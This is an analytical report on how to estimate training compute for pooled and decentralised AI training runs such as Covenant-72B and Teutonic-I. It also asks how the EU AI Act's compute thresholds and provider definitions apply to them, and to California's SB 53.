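**Peak and achieved speed.** It is easy to forget utilisation, partly because introductory examples leave it out on purpose. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Training Compute Thresholds* multiplies the peak speed of an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, by one week to get 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and says in a footnote that this is simplified. At 40% utilisation, the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that week.

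A subtler mistake is to use the wrong kind of utilisation. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of about 94.5% for Covenant-72B, but this is a share of time: in each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. It does not measure how fast the chips worked during the 20 minutes, which we can estimate from the token count. A contributor's 11.8 million tokens per round take about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. The project expected each contributor to have at least eight B200 chips. Spread over eight chips and 20 minutes, this is about 540 TFLOP/s per chip. If the peak speed of a B200 is about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, utilisation during training was about 24%. Putting 94.5% into the hardware formula would make the total about four times too high. If $L$ includes the pauses for communication, the correct $U$ is the product of the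 two percentages, or about 23%.

**Contributors who join and leave.** When the number of chips changes, the European Commission tells providers to apply the formula to each period with a constant number and add up the results. In an open-entry run the number may change every round, so it is easier to record each contributor's chip-seconds and add those. Multiplying the number of people who ever took part by the length of the run can greatly overstate the total. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, over four times the average number in a round.

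**Mixed chips and averages.** For a mixture of chips, the Commission's formula uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation. In the invented ledger they do not. The average chip has a peak speed of 226 TFLOP/s, runs for 32 days and achieves 21% utilisation, and multiplying these averages by 2,160 chips loses over 40% of the compute. The H100s are faster, run for longer *and* achieve more of their peak, and separate averages hide the fact that these advantages belong to the same chips. The remedy is to calculate each group $i$ separately and add the results:

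$$C = \sum_i N_i \times L_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every GPU, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and the individual logs would be unmanageable. Averaging is sensible for a cluster of identical chips. In a pooled run, a coordinator can average only within groups of similar chips that ran under similar conditions.

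**Number formats.** The European Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, although it takes less time and energy. The format still matters for the hardware method, because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The coordinator therefore has to use the peak speed for the format each contributor used. The coordinator also has to avoid the speeds that some data sheets list for *sparse* arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the values, because these are twice the speed for ordinary training. Neither problem affects $6PD$, because switching to a shorter format does not change the number of operations per token.

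Very short number formats are harder to handle. The JRC's experts suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for models with binary weights, which replace most multiplications with additions. But they derive 0.16 from the energy the operations use. The additions still take place, so such a large reduction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that all operations count equally.

**Shared machines.** A volunteer's graphics card may be running a game or another AI model at the same time. According to the JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds*, GPU utilisation cannot currently be measured separately for each program on a shared chip. A coordinator who relies on the card's overall utilisation will count the other program's work as part of the training. The number of training steps the volunteer completed is a better record.

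**Double counting.** A contributor may rent chips from a cloud company, and both may report them. One machine may also appear under two account names, or one account may pass to a new owner, as Lidin and colleagues say can happen on the blockchain they used. A ledger organised by machine and time avoids most of this. The architecture method can also double count. If every contributor's software displays the number of tokens the *shared* model has trained on so far, and 100 contributors each report it, adding up the reports counts every token 100 times.

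### When the two methods disagree

A coordinator with enough records should use both methods and compare the results. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* did this for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It also cites earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two.

The comparison is a real check only if the utilisation figure comes from somewhere other than the token count. Developers often calculate utilisation by taking the number of tokens processed per second, multiplying by $6P$ and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. Putting that figure back into $N \times L \times H \times U$ cancels the hardware terms and leaves $6PD$. The two methods then agree perfectly even if the token count or the list of chips is wrong. (The 24% for Covenant-72B is a figure of this kind, so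 it cannot confirm the 4.8 × 10^23.)

If the results differ, the JRC's experts suggest reporting their harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the smaller number. Estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP have a harmonic mean of 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, while their ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just over it. The Commission did not adopt this suggestion, and it suits pooled runs poorly. A large gap between estimates in a pooled run often has a specific cause, such as a missing group of contributors or many rejected updates, and the coordinator should find that cause before averaging the estimates.

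### Reporting the total and the 30% margin

A provider that notifies the European Commission must give its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain any approximations. In the provider's best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. California's SB 53 does not prescribe a formula or a margin of error.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a documentation form with the same two-figure standard for compute. Signatories must also record hardware days for each type of chip, which the AI Office can request. The architecture method does not produce these figures. For the invented ledger, they would be 9,600 H100 days and 60,000 consumer-card days, and the coordinator could get them only from its contributors. The form allows "N/A" for training energy if a hardware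 provider withholds critical information, but not for hardware days.

The 30% margin applies to the total, so a poor estimate for one group may be acceptable if the group is small or the other figures are accurate. In the invented ledger, suppose the consumer cards' utilisation could be between 10% and 30%. This changes the total by up to about 17% in either direction, which is within the margin. If the H100s' utilisation could also be between 30% and 50%, and both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the error could reach about 34%, which exceeds the margin.

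If the same run were 18 times larger, the estimate would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's standard allows an error of up to 30%, so the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. More generally, with that margin of error, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the model is above or below the threshold.

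The margin does not raise the threshold from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model that used 1.1 × 10^25 has passed it, even if its provider estimated 9 × 10^24 in good faith. An estimate below the threshold does not by itself require the provider to notify the Commission, but the provider must closely monitor its actual and expected compute, and must notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. A coordinator with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 should therefore replace assumed figures with logged tokens as the run proceeds and update its projection regularly. For a dense model with a reliable token log, this can reduce the measurement error to a few percent.

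The margin presumably does not cover uncertainty about which work counts toward the total, so a coordinator near the threshold should report accepted and rejected work separately.

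## Comparing real pooled runs with the thresholds

Covenant-72B seems to have used the most compute of any finished pooled run, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. Since its release in March 2026, other projects have trained or announced models with more parameters, but no pooled run with a published compute total has used more.

### The largest runs so far

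| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could join | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Pluralis 8B | 8 billion | Unknown | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | Not a volunteer run | 0.6% to 6% | 0.06% to 0.6% |
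| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home users, cloud users and small operators | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | No outsiders | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Anyone | Unknown | Unknown |

Except for Pluralis's 8B model, the totals are six times parameters times tokens, and they cover only the main training. The Pluralis range comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which gives one range for that model, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience together. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that Covenant-72B's contributors send in only their updates and can speed up their own training software, so the team estimated the token count from the number of active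 contributors, the expected batch size and a correction for failed uploads. Even a 50% error would leave the run far below 10^25.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to these totals. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes what may be the largest model anyone has trained across the open internet, but the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. The run used roughly one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Macrocosmos also appears to have rented all 48 chips itself, from several providers, so this was closer to distributed training than to a pooled run.

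Orion-100B is still relevant to future totals because of how it divided the work. Covenant-72B's contributors each held the whole model, whereas Macrocosmos split each copy of Orion-100B across 16 single-chip machines and compressed the data passing between them 64-fold. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would on chips in one data centre. Pluralis, a startup that also splits models this way, says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a larger successor, Pluralis-13B, among the company's past runs. That run was a systems test in September 2026. If the method works for long runs, far more people could contribute to a large model.

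Teutonic-I has no compute total. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network on which it had run Covenant-72B, and other developers restarted its part of the network under the name Teutonic. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a blockchain services company, reported that these developers had committed to a trillion-parameter run for May. If the model were dense and were trained on as many tokens as Covenant-72B, that run would use 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold. In June, a competition to improve a much smaller model followed instead.

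Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest in which anyone could take the current best version of the model, train it further on any data and hardware, and submit the result. The submission became the new best version if it predicted text measurably better. Over 70 days, competitors entered 2,163 such contests and won 203. The strongest version emerged after 60 days, and nobody had to report the tokens or chips they used. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by then, competitors would have needed the equivalent of about 3,600 B200s running non-stop at the per-chip speed of Covenant-72B's contributors, who had the equivalent of roughly 200 in total. Teutonic-I is therefore very probably below the threshold, but this conclusion rests on how unlikely it is that competitors had that much hardware, not on a count of the compute they used. A proper count would also include the training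 behind the first version, and arguably the losing entries.

The organisations behind the earlier runs have not announced anything clearly larger. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move from Consilience to several new models in parallel, which splits the network's compute into a separate total for each model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant AI's founder said the team would continue its work outside Bittensor. The most plausible larger successor may be AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a planned run for which the organisers sought cloud companies, sovereign clouds and national computing centres. In spring 2026 they were still recruiting founding members.

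Pooled projects also train existing models further. Because the EU total includes the compute used to train the inherited weights, these models could cross the EU threshold much sooner, and the first pooled model to cross it may well be one of them. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines contributed to reinforcement learning on the existing model QwQ-32B, and generating answers took four times as much compute as the training itself. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists a model that the company post-trained entirely on its Psyche network.

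### Marin and donated compute

Marin, a project based at the nonprofit Open Athena to develop language models entirely in public, got much closer to the EU threshold with donated chips under central control. One donor, the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, provided the chips, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a ten-person lab running the model on GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave.

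Open Athena expected to finish on 1 December. The model in fact completed its pre-training on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens, as Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports. Marin's model is a mixture of experts that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

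That is a quarter of the EU threshold, 2.5% of California's, and five times Covenant-72B's total. Attention adds some compute, since the last part of training used texts of up to 65,000 tokens. Mistakenly multiplying by all 535 billion parameters would put Marin at 5.8 × 10^25, almost six times the EU threshold.

Marin's compute was donated rather than pooled. The run had one donor, one operator and one set of logs, which the team published during the run, so a regulator could easily have learned the total and identified the developer.

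### How soon a pooled run could reach the thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute of frontier models has recently grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this, and concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

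Legal thresholds are a nearer target than the frontier because they stay still. If the largest pooled run grows by a factor $g$ each year from a total of $C$, it reaches a threshold $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(T/C)}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

If pooled training compute grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in March 2027 and 10^26 FLOP in December 2027. This is an extrapolation, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

 

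Recent runs suggest slower growth. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) described INTELLECT-1 in December 2024. Between that run and Covenant-72B, 15 months later, the largest compute total among pooled runs with published token counts rose eightfold, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, a pooled run would reach 10^25 operations in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but no larger run has appeared in the nine months since March 2026.

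Epoch AI estimated the effective throughput of Templar, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Running continuously at that rate, a network would take about 129 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and three and a half years to perform 10^26.

However, Epoch AI's throughput figure seems inconsistent with the length of the run. At 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the contributors would have finished Covenant-72B in about six days. Its 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes add up to 91 days, which implies about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s of accepted work, or 9 × 10^16 with rejected updates included. Epoch AI's figure may be a theoretical peak for the chips. At the rate of accepted work, the same network would need about five years to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than 50 to reach 10^26, so a pooled run will reach these thresholds only by recruiting many more machines.

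To judge how many machines a project could recruit, Epoch AI looks at two older networks:

- **Folding@home** peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that would make about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's, if one ignores that AI training is a different workload.
- **Bitcoin** miners own about $30 billion of infrastructure. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 30 times California's threshold. This is a comparison of investment, not a claim that mining machines could train a model.

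Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs have room to grow 50- to 5,000-fold in total compute, and that the current growth could last three to six years. That looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, pooled runs would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast pooled runs have been gaining on the frontier. Growth of 50-fold, the low end of the range, would put pooled runs above the EU threshold but below California's.

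If the trend breaks, the most likely reason is money. Cruz puts the rent for eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. At Covenant-72B's speed, 10^25 FLOP of accepted work would cost about $34 million, and 10^26 about $340 million, even if validators rejected nothing. Covenant-72B's contributors earned blockchain tokens for their work, so their willingness to pay such rents depended on the token's price. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, published by TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor, reports that chip costs and token prices left them little room to improve. The project's team left the network within weeks of releasing the model. But a government or a single rich donor could supply the money at once, as the Huang foundation did for Marin, and extrapolating past growth would not predict this.

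### What pooled compute buys

Pooled training loses efficiency in two ways, and only one of them affects the relation between FLOP and capability. The other is time spent waiting for the network. INTELLECT-1's contributors spent about 18% of each round waiting, according to Lidin and colleagues. Idle chips perform no operations, so waiting makes a run longer and more expensive without adding to its FLOP total.

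The other loss comes from the training method. Contributors who train separately from the same starting point learn some of the same things, and averaging their updates yields less progress than one machine would make by taking the same steps in sequence. From published results on DiLoCo, the low-communication method behind INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. (A node here is a machine or cluster that trains its own copy.) Extending the pattern to 10,000 nodes gives a loss of about sixfold. For $n$ nodes, this amounts to

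$$C_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{C}{1.5^{\log_8 n}} \approx \frac{C}{n^{0.195}}$$

where $C_{\text{effective}}$ is the compute that a central run would need for the same performance. Performing 10^25 FLOP in the 91 days that Covenant-72B took would require about 350 contributors of the same size. The formula then gives a loss of about 3.1, so the model would perform like one that a single company had trained with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation naive, and eight nodes are a slender basis for a statement about 350. Newer methods may also lose less.

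Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against other models on seven standard benchmarks. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 71.3% |
| LLM360 K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 69.6% |
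| Psyche Consilience | Pooled | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 49.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 57.7% |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute, scoring higher on three benchmarks and lower on four. With about 17 accepted contributors per round, the formula predicts that effective compute falls by a factor of 1.7, which would leave Covenant-72B with about half of K2's. Its scores show no sign of such a gap. Its training method may have lost less effective compute than DiLoCo does, or better data may have made up the difference. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled because the models differ in data and training recipe.

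LLaMA-2 is also a modest standard for comparison, since it dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as far from the frontier, with perhaps 160 chips compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for frontier models. The developers fine-tuned the model outside the pooled run. The resulting chat version beat K2's at following instructions and on a set of competition mathematics problems, but did clearly worse on school mathematics, scoring 63.9% against 79.0%.

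Consilience is the clearest case of a pooled model that is weaker than its compute suggests. It used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks, and its MMLU result was no better than guessing. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested came from the first run of an unfinished project, and its data or settings may have lowered its scores more than pooling did. A regulator who ranked the two models by FLOP alone would still have placed the weaker one higher.

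The error can also go the other way. Dendrite Holdings reports that Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU with less than an eighth of Covenant-72B's parameters. Matching Covenant-72B's training compute would have taken about 9 trillion tokens. Teutonic-I's developers may have trained it on that many, or they may have used less compute more efficiently. Alternatively, some competitors may have trained on the benchmark questions, which the model's documentation does not rule out.

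Both thresholds would apply to a pooled model that is weaker than its FLOP suggests, because neither law adjusts the count for inefficient operations. In the run with 350 contributors, the EU presumption would apply at 10^25 FLOP even if the model performed like a centrally trained model that used a third as much compute. The provider could contest the EU presumption with benchmark results, but SB 53 has no such procedure.

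## Identifying the responsible provider under the EU AI Act

The 10^25 presumption applies to a model, but the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. A pooled run may involve a team that wrote the software, dozens of contributors, validators that select the updates and a network that pays for the work. The AI Act has no separate rule for such a group, so a regulator has to apply the general definition of a provider.

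### The parts of the definition

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A provider must meet all of these conditions, but in a pooled run different people may meet different ones.

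The definition of a provider covers whoever develops a model or has one developed. In one of the European Commission's examples, company A has company B develop a model and then releases it, and A is the provider. One could argue that contributors to a pooled training run develop the model, since they do most of the computation. But they are in B's position at most, because they follow someone else's training recipe and release nothing under their own names. Even supplying half of a run's compute would not alone make a contributor the provider.

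Uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, and the developer who uploaded it is the provider, not the repository's host. Offering the model through an app or a paid interface also counts as placing it on the market, as does using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. A coordinator that never publishes the finished weights may therefore still be a provider.

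If anyone can join a training run, it can be hard to say when the model first became available. Everyone who joined the Covenant-72B run received the current weights, and Lidin and colleagues also published intermediate checkpoints, so a regulator could argue that the model was on the EU market before its official release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and this exclusion fits weights that contributors downloaded only to train them.

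The condition about commercial activity is the least clear for pooled projects. Article 3 does not define commercial activity, and the European Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules. A company that gives a model away to attract customers is probably acting commercially, as is one whose contributors earn tradable tokens, even if nobody pays to use the model. Academics who publish a model purely for research have a better case for being outside the Act. When the Commission revised its draft of the 10^23 figure, it set aside several models that academic groups or research nonprofits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of models that should be in scope. That remark was only about examples, so a nonprofit with a model above 10^25 cannot safely treat it as an exemption.

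### Applying the definition to pooled runs

The European Commission's guidelines include an example close to a pooled run, in which different individuals or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium" that then places it on the market. The coordinator is usually the provider, but the collaborative or consortium itself might be, which the Commission wants to assess case by case.

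For an approved-contributor run, the usual answer works well. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, admitted the contributors and released the model, so it meets every part of the definition, assuming that the release was commercial. (At about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the model is below even the 10^23 indicator, so this matters mainly for a larger successor.)

The consortium itself is more likely to be the provider when several organisations direct the run jointly, as could happen with the AI Alliance's planned Project Tapestry. The definition of a provider includes any "other body", which may cover a consortium that is not a legal person. But someone has to sign the notification and pay any fine, and it is unclear from the example how the members would share the liability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a consortium with no revenue could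 be fined up to €15 million. Members would do well to name the provider in their founding agreement.

When anyone can apply to contribute to training, the contributors are harder to identify, but the provider may still be identifiable. Covenant AI's team chose Covenant-72B's architecture and data, fine-tuned the chat version itself and published the weights under the company's name. It could not choose who applied to contribute, but the definition of a provider doesn't require that. Covenant AI is very probably the provider if its release was commercial. It would then already have some duties, because the model's training compute of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP is above the 10^23 indicator.

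The Bittensor network, which ran the reward system, slightly complicates identifying the provider. The Block reported Covenant AI's allegation that Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, kept authority over it. Even if this is true, controlling rewards is different from developing a model and releasing it under one's own name. Covenant AI's departure from the network within weeks of the release raises a more practical difficulty, because a provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. Leaving does not end those duties, but if a project team dissolves, nobody is left to carry them out.

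The definition of a provider does not clearly identify anyone when a training run has no coordinator. Each participant develops a small part of the model, and nobody has it developed on their behalf. If an outsider then copies the finished weights to a public repository, that person has made the model available without developing it, and the participants may not have released anything.

Under a European Commission rule, a developer outside the EU can exclude its model from the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. By analogy, the Commission could treat the first company that builds a product on a coordinator-free model as its provider. But the rule depends on a developer having excluded the model, and no developer has done so here. The company would also have to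 document a training run it took no part in.

### The duties that need a responsible party

Most pooled projects publish their weights, so their providers can often use the Act's open-source exemptions. These disappear when a model enters the systemic-risk class:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
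| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. The provider also must not charge for access. Paying contributors in tokens does not by itself violate this condition, because the payment goes to the people who train the model. A project that offered its model only on its own paid platform, perhaps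 to fund those payments, would lose the exemptions even at 10^24 FLOP.

The authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that the provider appoints in writing before releasing the model. The AI Office can then deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. Under Article 54 (reproduced in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*), a representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Having a representative could help a regulator reach a scattered project, but only if somebody has the authority to appoint one.

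Cybersecurity may be the hardest duty to carry out. The European Commission expects adequate protection for the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure. In a run like Covenant-72B's, the infrastructure belongs to dozens of contributors, and each holds the whole model. Theft matters less if the project intends to publish the weights, but the coordinator still has to guard against sabotage on machines it can't inspect.

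The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, also assumes a fairly conventional organisation. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must give the people in these roles enough staff, money and computing power, under the oversight of the provider's management bodies. A startup that coordinates a pooled run can do this, but a loose community would first have to create the management bodies.

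### Estimating compute before contributors arrive

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will. A reasonably foreseeable crossing is enough, so the duty can arise long before training ends. It can also arise before the model is on the market, when nobody yet meets the full definition of a provider. The guidelines therefore cover those who train a model "with a view to placing it on the market", which would include a coordinator that plans a release.

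The early deadline is based on recital 112 of the Act, which assumes an "upfront allocation of compute resources" that the coordinator of an open-entry run cannot make.

Too few contributors joined the Covenant-72B training run, so the team had to change its schedule for the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over the expected length of the run, but the team held it flat for 13,500 steps (about 450 rounds, or nearly a week) in the middle of the run before lowering it further. The token target did not change, so neither did the expected compute. A coordinator whose token target implies total compute above the threshold should therefore notify before training starts, even if it is unsure that enough contributors will join.

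A run with no compute target is harder to project because it lasts for as long as contributors keep coming. If such a run has reached 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^23 a day, it will cross the 10^25 threshold in 20 days. The coordinator can foresee this, so the two-week notice period has started and will end before the crossing. If new contributors then triple the daily rate, the crossing is less than seven days away, and the model may pass the threshold before the notice is due. The coordinator has to update its projection whenever participation changes much.

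An open-entry coordinator can also limit the uncertainty by capping the work it accepts, which gives it a maximum to plan with even though it cannot reserve chips. Lidin and colleagues accepted updates from at most 20 contributors per round. With the batch sizes they used, that caps accepted work at about 10^20 FLOP per round, or 7 × 10^21 a day. At that rate, a run would need almost four years to reach 10^25. The cap works only if contributors cannot enlarge their batches, and any rejected work that counts towards the total would be additional.

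### When one group continues another's model

The European Commission calls someone who changes another provider's model a *downstream modifier*. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

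The rule is relative because training a given amount of new data into a large model takes more compute than training it into a small one. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is presumed to be in it too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

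Now take two independent groups. Group A trains an open model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. Group B downloads the weights, trains them with another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result under its own name. Inherited weights count, so B's model has a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and is above the threshold. Yet neither group clearly has to notify anyone:

- A's own model never reached 10^25. The lifecycle that A must monitor includes further training by A or on its behalf, and B is neither.
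- B added 30% of A's compute, which is less than a third. Under the one-third rule, B is not the provider of the modified model.

The presumption for modified models doesn't help either, because A's model was never in the systemic-risk class.

If a single organisation had done both stages, they would be part of one model's lifecycle, and the organisation would be the provider of a model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of being able to foresee that total, which would be at the latest when it committed to the second stage. The same would hold if B worked on A's behalf. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important sign of who is really modifying a model. With open weights, B has its own copy, which makes B look independent of A.

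The gap is fairly narrow for a single handover. Let $C_A$ be the compute of the original model, $b$ the compute that the next group adds, and $T$ the threshold. The model crosses without a new provider if

$$T - C_A < b \le \frac{C_A}{3}$$

which is possible only if $C_A$ is more than three-quarters of $T$, or 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If B had added 3.0 × 10^24 to A's model, or 37.5%, it would have become a provider, and since the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, the ordinary presumption would apply to it directly.

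A model that starts with less compute can still cross the threshold if more groups modify it in turn. If a model begins with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and each new group adds 30% of the total it inherits, the fourth successor brings the total to 1.14 × 10^25. The guidelines compare a modification with "the original model" but do not specify whether, for the fourth group, this means the third group's model or the first one. If it means the first one, and each group adds 30% of that model's compute, it takes six successors to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

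The result also depends on which compute the groups count. For a model without systemic risk, the one-third rule uses the narrow measure of training compute, which leaves out data generation. Suppose A spent 1.0 × 10^24 of its 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on generating private training text. Its narrow count is then 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is about 2.3 × 10^24, so B becomes a provider if all of its 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP went into training steps.

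If B cannot find out or estimate how much compute A used, B compares its own compute with a fixed threshold instead. For an original model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. B's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP is 72 times as much, so B would become a provider if A's records were too poor to support an estimate. The fixed threshold could matter for someone who continues training Teutonic-I, which has no published token count. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, so assuming it is dense, the threshold corresponds to about 650 billion tokens of further training.

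Teutonic-I was produced by a contest with 203 successive winning entries. It is more natural to say that the organisers had the competitors develop the model than to treat each entry as a separate modification by an independent group. Whoever released the model under their own name would then be the provider, and all the training would belong to one lifecycle. If the entries were separate modifications, most of them might fall below the one-third threshold, and the final model might have no clear provider.

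### Whether the Commission could close the gap

The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the one-third rule is only indicative. Because 30% is close to a third, the European Commission could find B's change significant if B's model did much better on benchmarks. The guidelines also do not bind the courts. Because B trained a model and released it under its own name, a court that read Article 3 literally could well conclude that B developed it.

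Still, B would have reason to complain about a fine. The European Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, which sounds like a firm rule. The Commission also could not simply hold responsible whichever group takes the total over 10^25 FLOP. If A had used 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a hobbyist who added 2 × 10^22 would cross the threshold with a minor change and would have to evaluate and secure a model trained almost entirely by somebody else.

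The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it may do so if a model presents systemic risks and nobody has notified the Commission about it. It may also designate any general-purpose model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. These criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the types of input and output, and the training compute. According to the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can judge compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, which would help if nobody counted the operations in a pooled run.

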